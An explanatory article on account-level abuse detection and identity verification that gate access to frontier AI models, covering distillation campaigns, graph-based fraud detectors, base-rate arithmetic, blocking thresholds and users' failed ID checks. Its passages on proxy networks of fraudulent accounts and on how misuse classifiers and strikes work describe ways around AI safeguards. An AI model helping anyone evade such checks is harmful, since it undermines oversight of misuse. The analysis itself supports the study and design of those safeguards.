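# Collateral harm from account-level abuse signals used to gate access to frontier AI models

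## What account-level gating is and why companies use it

Account-level gating is the practice of allowing, limiting or refusing access to an AI model, or to one of its features, based on facts about the customer's account. Such a fact can be an identity document, a payment card, a phone number, a network address, a device, or a link to another account. A fact becomes an account-level signal when a company uses it to judge the risk of abuse. Companies that run frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, rely on these signals to decide whom to serve, and the signals sometimes flag the wrong people. Collateral harm is the loss of access, money, data, privacy or work suffered by people who were not misusing the model.

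### How people reach a model, and why its owner can refuse them

Most users of models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude reach them through a chat app, either free or on a monthly subscription. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model, and they usually pay by the amount of text. Businesses can often get the same models from a cloud provider or an authorised reseller. Other people use a model through another firm's product, perhaps without knowing whose model it is. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers people who use its models in any of these ways.

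The company tends to know less about users further along this chain. According to the technology site Botcrawl, OpenAI has said that it has less direct visibility into who is making a request on third-party platforms and why, and that its more permissive cybersecurity models may come with limits there.

On all of these routes, the model stays on computers that the company or its cloud partner controls. The customer sends a request and gets an answer but never holds the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The owner can therefore refuse the next request at any time. If anyone can download a model's weights, there is no account to close. Because of this difference, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that developers offer the most capable systems only through hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with users identified, activity logged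 and access revocable, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party.

### Signals about the account and filters on the request

A filter on a single request checks what the user typed. If someone asks for a program that steals passwords, the model refuses, or a classifier (a program that scores text for harm) blocks the answer. Anyone else who typed the same request should get much the same refusal. An account-level signal doesn't depend on what the user typed. For example, a payment card that has paid for forty accounts in a week looks suspicious even if all forty accounts have only asked for recipes.

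One problem with only filtering requests is that the same words can serve opposite purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type this to fix the flaws, and an intruder might type it about stolen code to exploit them. OpenAI concedes that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for good-faith work. Its answer is to consider the user as well as the request. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports the company's view that access decisions should depend on who is using the tool.

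Some abuse also can't be detected from any single request. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a company that distils a rival's model needs a great many outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, and thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, and the pattern was visible only when the accounts were examined together. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic.

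The two methods overlap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes monitoring (detecting attempts to access a dangerous capability) from access restrictions (allowing only vetted users to access it). But it also suggests restricting users who often trigger the monitors, in which case repeated flagged requests count against the account. For API customers, Anthropic bases its warnings on the level of violating behaviour across the customer's entire API account, so a firm with ten thousand end users can be warned because of a handful of them.

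### What the checks are for

In identity verification, a person shows a government document and often a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three purposes for it: preventing abuse, enforcing the company's policies and complying with the law. These purposes, and those of other account checks, cover at least five aims, which do not all concern the same kind of person.

The aim companies talk about most is stopping misuse, which Shah and colleagues define as a user intentionally instructing the AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure. Biological weapons are the other persistent concern. Fraud and deception are more everyday concerns. For example, Anthropic reports in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms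 used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

For this reason, companies have added know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a banking procedure for establishing who a customer is, to their safety plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes chip maker Nvidia's framework, which includes KYC screening for users with high output needs. The same review scored that framework at 0% for proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

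Stopping distillation is a different aim, since a distiller may never ask for anything dangerous. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic made the attribution itself, with some corroboration from industry partners. It says it worries that distilled copies will lack the original's safeguards and end up in military or surveillance systems. It also has a commercial interest in not training its competitors' models, and the same checks serve both purposes.

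Companies also restrict access by geography, regardless of what the customer does with the model. A supported region is a country or territory where a company officially offers its models, and Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives legal, regulatory and security risks as the reasons for refusing service elsewhere. Anthropic also bars any company that is more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions from using Claude, wherever that company operates. Sanctions law, which forbids business with certain countries and named persons, is another reason to restrict access.

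Gating to keep out minors depends only on the user's age. Claude's consumer product is for adults, and according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs that the user is under 18.

The last aim is to avoid being cheated. People pay with stolen cards, open one account after another to collect free trials, or share a single subscription. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examines providers' terms on this kind of conduct, including account sharing, repeated use of free allowances, evasion of usage limits, and relays that pass a model's answers on to other users. Those users may be doing ordinary work.

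### Why the aim decides what counts as an error

A false positive is a legitimate account that the system treats as abusive. The idea is fairly simple for misuse. If a company bans a nurse for suspected malware writing when she has only asked about shift rotas, her account is a false positive.

Regional rules are harder to assess because a correct ban can still cause collateral harm. A student in an unsupported country might get an account and use it only to practise English grammar. The student has broken the rule, so banning them is not a false positive, but they have misused nothing and lose whatever was in the account. A count of false positives would miss this harm. The same is largely true of a 16-year-old who is banned after using Claude for homework, but an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager is a false positive.

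The aim of a restriction also determines which replies could help a wronged user. Someone accused of misuse can reply that they did nothing harmful, but that is irrelevant to a regional ban. A document can within minutes settle how old a user is, but it provides very little evidence of whether they are distilling a model.

Blocked users often do not know what accusation to respond to. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) described a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, who said that Anthropic blocked his paid account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. Anthropic may have thought he was in Russia, which would be a mistake if his description is accurate. It may have objected to his nationality, though Meduza found no such restriction in the published policy. Or it may have seen something in his usage,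 and the timing was a coincidence. The cause remains unknown because these are users' own reports, and Anthropic gave him no explanation and had not commented on the complaints when Meduza wrote. Another user, in Georgia, published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals associated with your account" without saying which rule he had broken.

Anthropic's general explanations have not always separated these aims either. A saved copy of its identity-check page from April 2026, in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, gives a single list of reasons for a ban after verification: repeated policy violations, account creation from an unsupported location, breaches of the terms of service, and use by under-18s. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports 11.4 million banned Claude accounts for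 the first half of 2026. Because bans can have any of these reasons, that total is not a count of people whom the company caught doing harm.

### What can happen to an account

A ban is only the far end of the scale. From mild to severe, a company can:

- Warn the user, or slow down and cap the account's use.
- Ask for an extra check, such as an identity document or business papers, before the customer goes any further.
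- Leave the customer with a weaker or more cautious model. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an organisation that fails the check keeps its existing access and goes without whatever the check would have unlocked.
- Refuse one feature or one kind of work while the rest of the service carries on.
- Suspend the account. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold over unusual activity, and a member whose own account is in good standing then loses the use of that organisation's account.
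- End access for good.

Which of these a company chooses probably matters as much to an innocent user as the accuracy of the signal. A customer wrongly denied a new model is inconvenienced but can keep using the old one, while a wrongful ban can stop a business in the middle of a job.

Users of coding tools describe losing work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some users who faced new identity prompts in November 2026 reported interruptions to their work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and some had paid for access for a year or longer. Banned users may also lose data, because they can still export it from Claude but Anthropic may restrict what they get, depending on the violation. Users may also lose money. The man in New Zealand said that Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the block.

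Unlike the other losses, the loss of privacy also affects people who pass the check. They hand over a passport and a picture of their face to keep using something they already had. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, generally expects security benefits from the checks, but it points out that simple queries do not need so much assurance of identity and predicts that some users will leave for services that do not ask. People who have no acceptable document, live in the wrong country or cannot get an answer from support are excluded.

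### How gating spread

OpenAI introduced document checks on its developer platform in April 2025 under the name Verified Organization. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) described the process as a way to unlock advanced models. OpenAI said it added the checks because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies (quoted in Gülen, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, 2025). Gülen thought that fear of intellectual-property theft might have been another reason. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule on 4 September 2025.

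In 2026 companies extended gating to individual users and divided access into tiers. On 5 February OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers stronger cybersecurity capabilities to users who establish their identity and good faith. By mid-April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and had added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer of their legitimate requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic began identity checks on Claude users in April.

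Perhaps the best practical case for knowing who one's customers are comes from June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* explained that Anthropic withdrew both models from everybody because it had no immediate way to verify who its users were. A working identity check would have let Americans keep their access, but foreign users would still have lost theirs, even though hardly any of them can have been misusing a model that was a few days old.

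By the autumn, the checks also applied to intermediaries. Anthropic's revised usage policy, with clearer wording on location and ownership, took effect on 12 November. On 20 November, OpenAI began requiring approval for outside services that connect users directly to its models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations themselves.

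## How signals become a decision to block

A block usually comes at the end of a pipeline. The company collects signals about an account, combines them into a risk score, and acts on the account if the score exceeds a threshold. The abuse it confirms then becomes training data for the next version of the detector. AI companies publish little about their pipelines, but payment and social-media companies have fought mass-produced fake accounts for longer, and some have described their detectors in research papers.

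### From a signal to an action

The simplest detectors are fixed rules, such as flagging any user who sends friend requests too quickly. A rule only catches what somebody has already noticed, so large services also train models on past examples of abusive and legitimate accounts. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Facebook had run for more than two years. When someone uses the site, the system may start gathering facts about the people, groups, devices and network addresses connected to their account. It summarises these as more than 20,000 numbers, such as the average age of the user's friends. A model turns the numbers into a score for each type of abuse, such as spam or scams, and Facebook acts on the accounts with high scores. It rechecks new accounts more often than old ones because an established account has already passed many checks.

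A trained model can also flag legitimate users for behavior they share with abusers. One of Facebook's experimental spam detectors learned to associate posting links with spam and flagged almost everyone who posted one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a comparable pipeline for cybersecurity misuse, which starts from the content of requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model judges whether they are dangerous. OpenAI tracks each account's risk over time through strikes. Flagged sessions get further automated analysis and, in certain high-risk cases, human review. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

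OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately hard examples. It caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts (its recall), and 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous (its precision). On model answers, recall was 88.8% and precision 24.1%. OpenAI accepted the low precision to catch more dangerous items. These figures are not the share of bans that are right or wrong, because the examples were unusually hard and a flag is not yet a ban. Requiring several strikes should filter out many random mistakes, but it will help a penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's systems) much less, because the monitor will tend to make the same mistake about their work every day.

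According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an API customer's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends the organisation a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Customers can attach an identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. But OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, even if the block was a mistake. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a milder response to suspected hacking, in which the loss of access is temporary and support can restore it early.

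None of these documents gives the value of a threshold. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its system card as a public summary of an internal report, without details that might help attackers, and says that thresholds vary between products and will change. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions classifiers and account-level actions, but no thresholds or signal weights. Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours, so there is a real reason for this secrecy. But the reason applies much more to signals and weights than to error rates, because an attacker can't do much with the knowledge that, say, 2% of bans are wrong.

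### How suspicion spreads along a link

Many detectors judge an account partly by the accounts it is linked to. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection*, explained why this works at Alipay, the Chinese payment service. Devices cost money, so an attacker runs many accounts on a few of them. Campaigns are also short, so the accounts tend to be busy at the same times. Alipay's first attempt used both facts in three steps:

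1. Link any two accounts that have logged in on the same device during some period. A "device" can be a phone, a phone number or a network address, and a payment card would work in the same way.
2. Count each account's activity in each hour of the day. For each linked pair, multiply the two counts hour by hour and add up the results. If the total is below a set value, cut the link.
3. Give every account a score equal to the size of the group it is still in.

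The second step is meant to protect people who share a device by chance. The protection is imperfect because two colleagues who both work hard from nine to five would also get a high total.

Suppose a reseller runs 200 accounts on an AI service, and a small firm has 12 accounts that share a company card. An employee of the firm buys a used laptop from the reseller and logs in on it. If the second step keeps that link, the two groups merge into one group of 212. All 12 of the firm's accounts then have a score of 212, including those of the eleven people who have never touched the laptop.

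Real groups can be just as mixed. Liu and colleagues show one from Alipay's data in which 183 devices link 20 normal accounts and 7 malicious ones. If Alipay had banned the whole group, about three quarters of the bans would have been wrong.

Better methods give some links more weight than others. Alipay's later system uses a neural network on the graph of accounts and devices, and learns from past cases how much weight to give each type of device. In one week's data, it gave the most informative type about 35 times the weight of the least informative. Over four weeks, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for the three-step method.

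Alipay then treated the 10,000 highest-scoring new accounts each day as at risk, and its security staff later judged over 98% of them to be malicious. Because this was a daily quota rather than a fixed threshold, the list would have contained 10,000 accounts even on a day with no attacks.

Facebook's detector goes further and uses only facts about what surrounds an account, not the account's own attributes, because an attacker can easily change their own profile but not the behaviour of hundreds of other people. Attackers could still sabotage a victim by befriending them with abusive accounts until the victim looks abusive too. Xu and colleagues think this would be hard, because one bad link is not enough and the victim would have to accept several requests. Customers of an AI service have less of this protection because they don't usually have hundreds of friends on the service, so one shared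 card or device may be most of what the company knows about an account's connections.

AI companies use links between accounts to detect abuse. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns to particular laboratories through correlated network addresses and request metadata (the technical details sent along with a request). It found that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Banning those accounts would be correct under Anthropic's rules, but it would also cut off the unrelated customers, some of whom may not have known whose accounts they were using.

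### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate accounts that a system wrongly flags. One can infer little from a low rate about the share of bans that are wrong without also knowing how common abuse is.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a service has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts, or 90,000. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags 499,500 of the 99.9 million legitimate accounts. Only about 15% of the accounts it flags are abusive, even though it leaves 99.5% of legitimate users alone.

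If engineers cut the false positive rate to 0.05%, the detector flags 49,950 legitimate accounts and about 64% of its flags are correct. To match the 98% that Alipay reported, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.002%, or one wrong flag for every 54,000 legitimate accounts.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive. Xu and colleagues estimated that 5.2% of active Facebook accounts would have been abusive without their detector. If 5% of the accounts in the example were abusive, about 90% of the accounts flagged by the original detector, with its 0.5% false positive rate, would be abusive. So the high precision that Facebook and Alipay report doesn't show that an AI company would do equally well with the same methods. Its precision might be much lower when it is looking for something rare, such as people who want help with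 a biological weapon, and about as high for free-trial fraud, which is probably far more common.

Outsiders can't check this without the base rate. Alipay withheld the ratio of malicious to normal accounts in its data, calling such numbers "extremely sensitive".

### Adding a second check

A company can challenge the accounts it flags instead of banning them all. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook gives suspected fake accounts challenges such as a puzzle, a phone confirmation or an identity check. Kozlov and colleagues estimated that on a platform with billions of users, even a detector with 99% precision would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day, which would imply tens of millions of flags a day. A challenge gives those people a way to regain access, and the company can make it harder when the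 detector assigns a higher probability that the account is fake.

In the example with the 0.5% false positive rate, the company could also require flagged users to pass an identity check. If 10% of the flagged legitimate users cannot or will not pass it, and 40% of the flagged abusers pass it (again, illustrative inputs), the company blocks 54,000 abusers and 49,950 legitimate users. About 52% of the users it blocks are abusers, up from 15% without the check.

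That is a big improvement, but the company lets 36,000 abusers back in, now with verified identities, and 449,550 legitimate users have to prove who they are to keep their accounts. Cutting the first detector's false positive rate to 0.05% would have shut out the same number of legitimate users without any identity checks, and would have blocked all 90,000 of the abusers it caught. But that may be much harder to do.

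Passing a challenge is weak evidence of innocence if many abusers can pass it. Kozlov and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of accounts that had passed Facebook's challenges in August 2018. Human reviewers judged about 41% of these accounts abusive, not counting the few that a strict bot rule had caught.

Failing an identity check is ambiguous too. Facebook tracks how many people drop out at each step. A high count shows that a step is a serious obstacle, but not whether the people who gave up were attackers, had no passport, or didn't want to send one.

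### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an account has probability *p* of being abusive. Let *L* be the harm of missing an abuser and *H* the harm of blocking a legitimate user. Blocking does not always stop the abuse, since the abuser may return through another account or use another model, so let *e* be the share of blocked abusers who are stopped.

If the company blocks the account, it avoids an expected harm of *p·e·L*. It causes an expected harm of *(1−p)·H*, because there is a chance of *1−p* that the user is innocent. Blocking therefore pays when

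*p·e·L > (1−p)·H*

Solving for *p* gives *H / (H + e·L)* as the threshold above which to block. The table shows this threshold for three sizes of harm, again with illustrative values.

| Share of blocked abusers really stopped (*e*) | *L* is 10 times *H* | *L* is 1,000 times *H* | *L* is 1,000,000 times *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.001% |
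| 1% | 91% | 9.1% | 0.01% |

The formula requires a real probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Shah and colleagues suggest monitoring with classifiers that output the probability of harm, but that number can be taken at face value only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the accounts it scores at 20% turn out to be abusive. The harms are even harder to estimate. Kozlov and colleagues think such harms can typically be given a monetary value only in narrow cases such as online purchases. A company that counts only the lost subscription as *H*, and ignores the customer's lost work, will block too many people.

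The usual argument for a very low threshold is that catastrophic misuse would be so bad that preventing it justifies almost any number of wrongful blocks. If one missed abuser could help cause a pandemic, *L* might be many millions of times *H*, and the threshold given by the formula is then low enough to justify blocking on very slight suspicion.

As it stands, though, this argument could justify blocking every account without looking at any signals. In the example service, where 0.1% of the 100 million accounts are abusive, it would do so if each abuser did more than 999 times as much harm as a wrongful block and blocking always stopped the abuser.

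It is a mistake to treat every abuser as the worst one, because most probably want something like free usage. If one abuser in 10,000 wanted to cause mass death, the chance that a random account belonged to such a person would be one in ten million. *L* should also include only the harm that the model's help would add, since many plots would fail anyway. The risk of a pandemic might still justify a very low threshold, but that argument does not apply to account sharing or ordinary spam.

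The argument also weakens as *e* falls. When the threshold is low, cutting *e* to a tenth of its value raises the threshold about tenfold, and if blocking stops no abusers, it is never worthwhile. *e* may well be lowest for the most dangerous people, since a well-funded group can buy another account more easily than a teenager can. It is an empirical question how many abusers the checks stop. A defender of low thresholds can fairly reply that when *L* is a million times *H*, the threshold is only 0.01% even if *e* is 1%.

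*H* also matters, because some of the people a cybersecurity filter wrongly blocks are fixing the flaws that attackers exploit. Blocking them does some of the damage the filter is meant to prevent. A company can reduce *H* by responding with something milder than a ban. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious requests to a less capable model and letting affected users regain the stronger one by verifying their identity. OpenAI also planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. Extreme risks can justify acting on slight suspicion, but they are a stronger reason to withhold one dangerous capability than to close the whole account.

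### How mistakes become training data

A detector learns from accounts already labelled abusive or legitimate, and many of those labels come from older detectors. Facebook trained the first stage of its model on about 30 million accounts that rules, user reports and other automatic systems had marked as fake. It sampled its legitimate examples from accounts it had never acted against. When reviewers checked a sample of the automatic labels, between 90% and 95% were right. If that range held for all 30 million, between 1.5 and 3 million accounts were wrongly marked as fake, and the model was trained to treat them as abusive. Facebook reduced the effect of these errors by training a second stage on 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had labelled.

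Appeals correct some errors. When a Facebook user appeals, a reviewer looks at the account, and the decision becomes a new label. But if a wrongly banned user doesn't appeal, the company's records don't distinguish that ban from a correct one, so the next detector may learn to repeat the error. Abusers whom the detector misses can also end up among the examples of legitimate accounts.

This can make a poor detector look excellent. The illustrative service with the 0.5% false positive rate and no identity check blocks 589,500 accounts, 499,500 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wrongly blocked users appeal and all of them win, the company reverses 24,975 bans. Judging by those reversals, it would conclude that about 4% of its bans were wrong, when the true figure is about 85%. For the same reason, the ban and appeal counts that AI companies publish cannot by themselves show how many bans were mistaken.

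A platform can check whether a suspicious account is abusive by waiting to see what it does. Alipay labels suspicious new accounts only after watching them for a long time. Facebook has sometimes used a "holdout group", a random sample of flagged accounts that it leaves alone until it can see whether the predicted abuse happens. Xu and colleagues say that Facebook doesn't use holdouts for every type of abuse, because some of those accounts do real damage in the meantime. Using one for suspected bioweapons work would be reckless, and that is also where the case for a low blocking threshold is strongest.

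Reviewers can check a random sample of flagged accounts, whether or not the users have appealed. Facebook did this for a month and found that its detector's precision never fell below 97%. An AI company could audit its bans the same way, although a reviewer who sees the same misleading link as the detector may well make the same mistake.

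## Identity checks with documents and selfies

Identity checks let a company ask users who they are instead of guessing from payment cards, network addresses and other account-level signals. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used Persona, a San Francisco firm that runs these checks for other businesses.

### What happens during a check

Anthropic tells users they may be prompted to verify their identity when they open certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. OpenAI mostly asks for verification from developers who want particular models or features, but it occasionally asks ordinary users to prove they are eligible for its services. Its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. Neither company's help page lists the signals that lead to a prompt.

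The user then photographs a physical document, such as a passport or driving licence. Both companies refuse scans, screenshots and digital licences, presumably because these are easier to fake. Next, the user takes a selfie. According to Persona's description, which a developer copied into the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, the software compares the details on the document with official databases and with other information the user has supplied. It then checks whether the selfie shows a live person rather than, for example, a printed photo. Finally, it compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.

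To compare two faces, the software turns each into a template, a set of numbers describing the face, and calculates how similar the templates are. The user passes if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold stops more people using somebody else's passport, but it also rejects more people using their own, especially if the photo is old. One developer in the thread *Organization could not be verified* failed twice with a valid document that had a slightly old photo, and then could not try again. OpenAI did not confirm that the photo was the reason.

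Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee access, because the AI company decides eligibility separately. Mike L (2025) reported in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that Persona confirmed his identity on 8 August 2025 and that OpenAI then refused him access without giving a reason. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* (2026), a member of that OpenAI programme reported moving to a new account, passing Persona's check, and getting a message that their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". A user who gets this message can't tell which of the two problems to fix. The Claude bans that came after users submitted a Russian passport may be another example, though Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the cause.

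Persona keeps the images from Anthropic's checks. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can open a record on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but it doesn't copy the images to its own systems. OpenAI has described a stricter arrangement for age checks in ChatGPT. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI as saying that it never sees the document, that Persona deletes the document after verification, and that OpenAI receives only confirmation that the user is an adult and some information about their age. OpenAI's page on organisation verification contains no such promise.

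### How the two companies' rules compare

| | OpenAI (October 2026) | Anthropic (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Original government photo ID from a supported country, including residence permits and work authorisation cards | Original government photo ID from most countries |
| Equipment | A device that can photograph the ID and, if requested, take a selfie | A phone with a camera |
| After a failure | Another try only if the notice offers one; no manual override | Several tries, then a help form |
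| Reuse of an identity | One account or organisation per person | No limit given on the help page |
| Business records | Legal name, address and contact details; tax or registration number and official documents if requested | Legal name, address and registration number |

The rule on retries probably makes the most difference to legitimate users. Chenchaohsun, in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, described being locked out after one attempt with a Taiwanese identity card. The developer suspected that the software had compared the Chinese name on the card with an English name on the account. They then had a passport and a matching profile ready, but OpenAI's support staff confirmed that they could neither reset the check nor allow another attempt.

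One person's mistake can also affect a whole company. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a firm reported that an employee had started the check and its authorised representative had then scanned their own document. The faces did not match, and the firm said that none of its account owners, including the representative, could restart the check.

OpenAI applied its rule against retries unevenly. In *My API key test Null because I can't validate org*, damiandeforge describes an identity check that timed out in 2025. Support suggested generating a new link but also wrote that retries were not supported. The developer complained again and later reported that somebody had resolved the case. Developers who don't know to keep complaining may never get a second chance.

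These forum posts show what a failed check can involve, but not how often checks fail, because people who pass in two minutes rarely post. In Alenezi's thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a security researcher in Saudi Arabia reported about ten failed attempts with an identity card and a passport. Another user had tried and failed more than a hundred times to photograph a Korean identity card. After that, OpenAI's system would not start a new check, so the user could not try the electronic passport they had obtained in the meantime. According to the two users, Saudi Arabia and South Korea are both supported. A third user had registered on an iPhone without trouble.

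### How the rules changed

When OpenAI introduced organisation checks in April 2025, each ID document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This blocked people who had verified the wrong account first. A developer in the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* had used an ID on a personal account and could not then verify the business that needed the models. Another user advised finding a different ID or waiting 90 days.

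By October 2026 OpenAI had dropped the 90-day wording and limited each individual to one account or organisation. It warns that attempting multiple verifications may lead to blocked access. These rules are awkward for consultants who manage several clients' accounts, and for anyone who tries to get around a failed check by opening a new account, as Chenchaohsun planned to do. OpenAI had also added business verification, in which it may check official registration or tax records and screen the organisation for risk. Some products require the business check, some the identity check and some both. Advertisers need only the business check.

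An organisation that fails verification keeps its existing access, but that access loses value as new models come out. In April 2025, according to the *OpenAI Non-Announcement* thread, unverified developers on OpenAI's three lower usage tiers could not use the new o3 and o4-mini models. Those on the two highest tiers could use them, but without some features. OpenAI soon held back its new image model as well. A year later, Chenchaohsun said that continuing with older models was not workable.

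In both the April and June 2026 versions of Anthropic's help page that Diffchecker preserves, a user could take the selfie with a computer's webcam, and the page covered only individuals. By early August, Anthropic had published new wording, in which it asks for a phone, sets out a separate procedure for organisations, and states explicitly that a document must not have expired.

In June, Anthropic described a narrower group of users who would face a check than its help page did. On 17 June it published a privacy policy, effective 8 July, that added identity documents, face images and facial geometry templates to the data it may collect. A spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. SC Media's *Anthropic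 updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) gave the same description. On this description, the check helps flagged users because they would otherwise lose their accounts.

But according to the help page, both before and after that statement, users could also be asked for verification when opening certain capabilities or during routine checks, even if they were not under suspicion. *Papers at the Front Door*, a personal newsletter (Avis, 2026), reports that in October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives security professionals fuller access to its models, and that every applicant must go through verification. The June statement therefore seems to describe one use of the checks at that time. The changes in the new privacy policy apply only to Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans, and business customers have separate terms.

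Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes a passage of the policy that describes verification as something users may choose to do. Users whose work is in the account have rather little choice.

### The case for knowing the customer

Proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI began with the computers used to train models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to build a frontier model, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government. Export controls on chips didn't stop foreign firms from renting the same chips over the internet, and a KYC scheme could close that gap without banning whole countries. The scheme wouldn't affect most cloud customers, because very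 few rent that much computing power.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) supported controlling who can use certain models with dangerous capabilities, and tracing outputs back to users, where the potential harm is high and other measures are not enough. They warned that such restrictions might reduce legitimate use more than misuse, so they wanted them to be targeted.

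An identity check might help in three main ways. First, someone who has shown their passport may be less willing to ask for help with a crime. Second, the company can give investigators a name if a court orders it to. Third, a ban becomes harder to escape. A reseller who needs 200 accounts can get 200 email addresses in an afternoon, but if each account needs a different person's document and face, the reseller has to find 200 willing people or else borrow or forge their identities.

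The third benefit depends on the company limiting how often a person can verify, as OpenAI does. Forrester guessed in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* (2025) that OpenAI introduced the checks partly to tie each developer to a single organisation and to block developers from certain countries.

However, identity checks make wrongful bans as hard to evade as correct ones. A wrongly banned user loses some money and a chat history but can often open another account, unless these checks let the company recognise the same person and refuse them again. In the threshold formula, identity checks raise both *e*, the share of blocked abusers who are actually stopped, and *H*, the harm of blocking a legitimate user. A company that adopts them therefore has more reason to offer a working appeal.

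Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called OpenAI's identity check a "baby step" and told IT Brew (2025) that anyone who thought a front-door lock was enough had a false sense of security. Her criticism is an argument for adding other safeguards to the check, which she regarded as a first step.

Avis bases a stronger objection on the September 2026 attacks on South Korean financial firms, in which the attacker used Claude Code and ARTEX, a free Chinese hacking tool, to steal data on roughly 68,000 people. The security firm CrowdStrike identified a suspect, with moderate confidence, because he had left his own folders open on the internet. Avis concludes that an identity register would have done no better. That may be right for this attacker, but careless criminals are the easiest to trace, and investigators identified the suspect only after the theft. ARTEX is the more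 general problem for KYC, because an attacker can run an open tool without an account anywhere.

### What happened when banks did it

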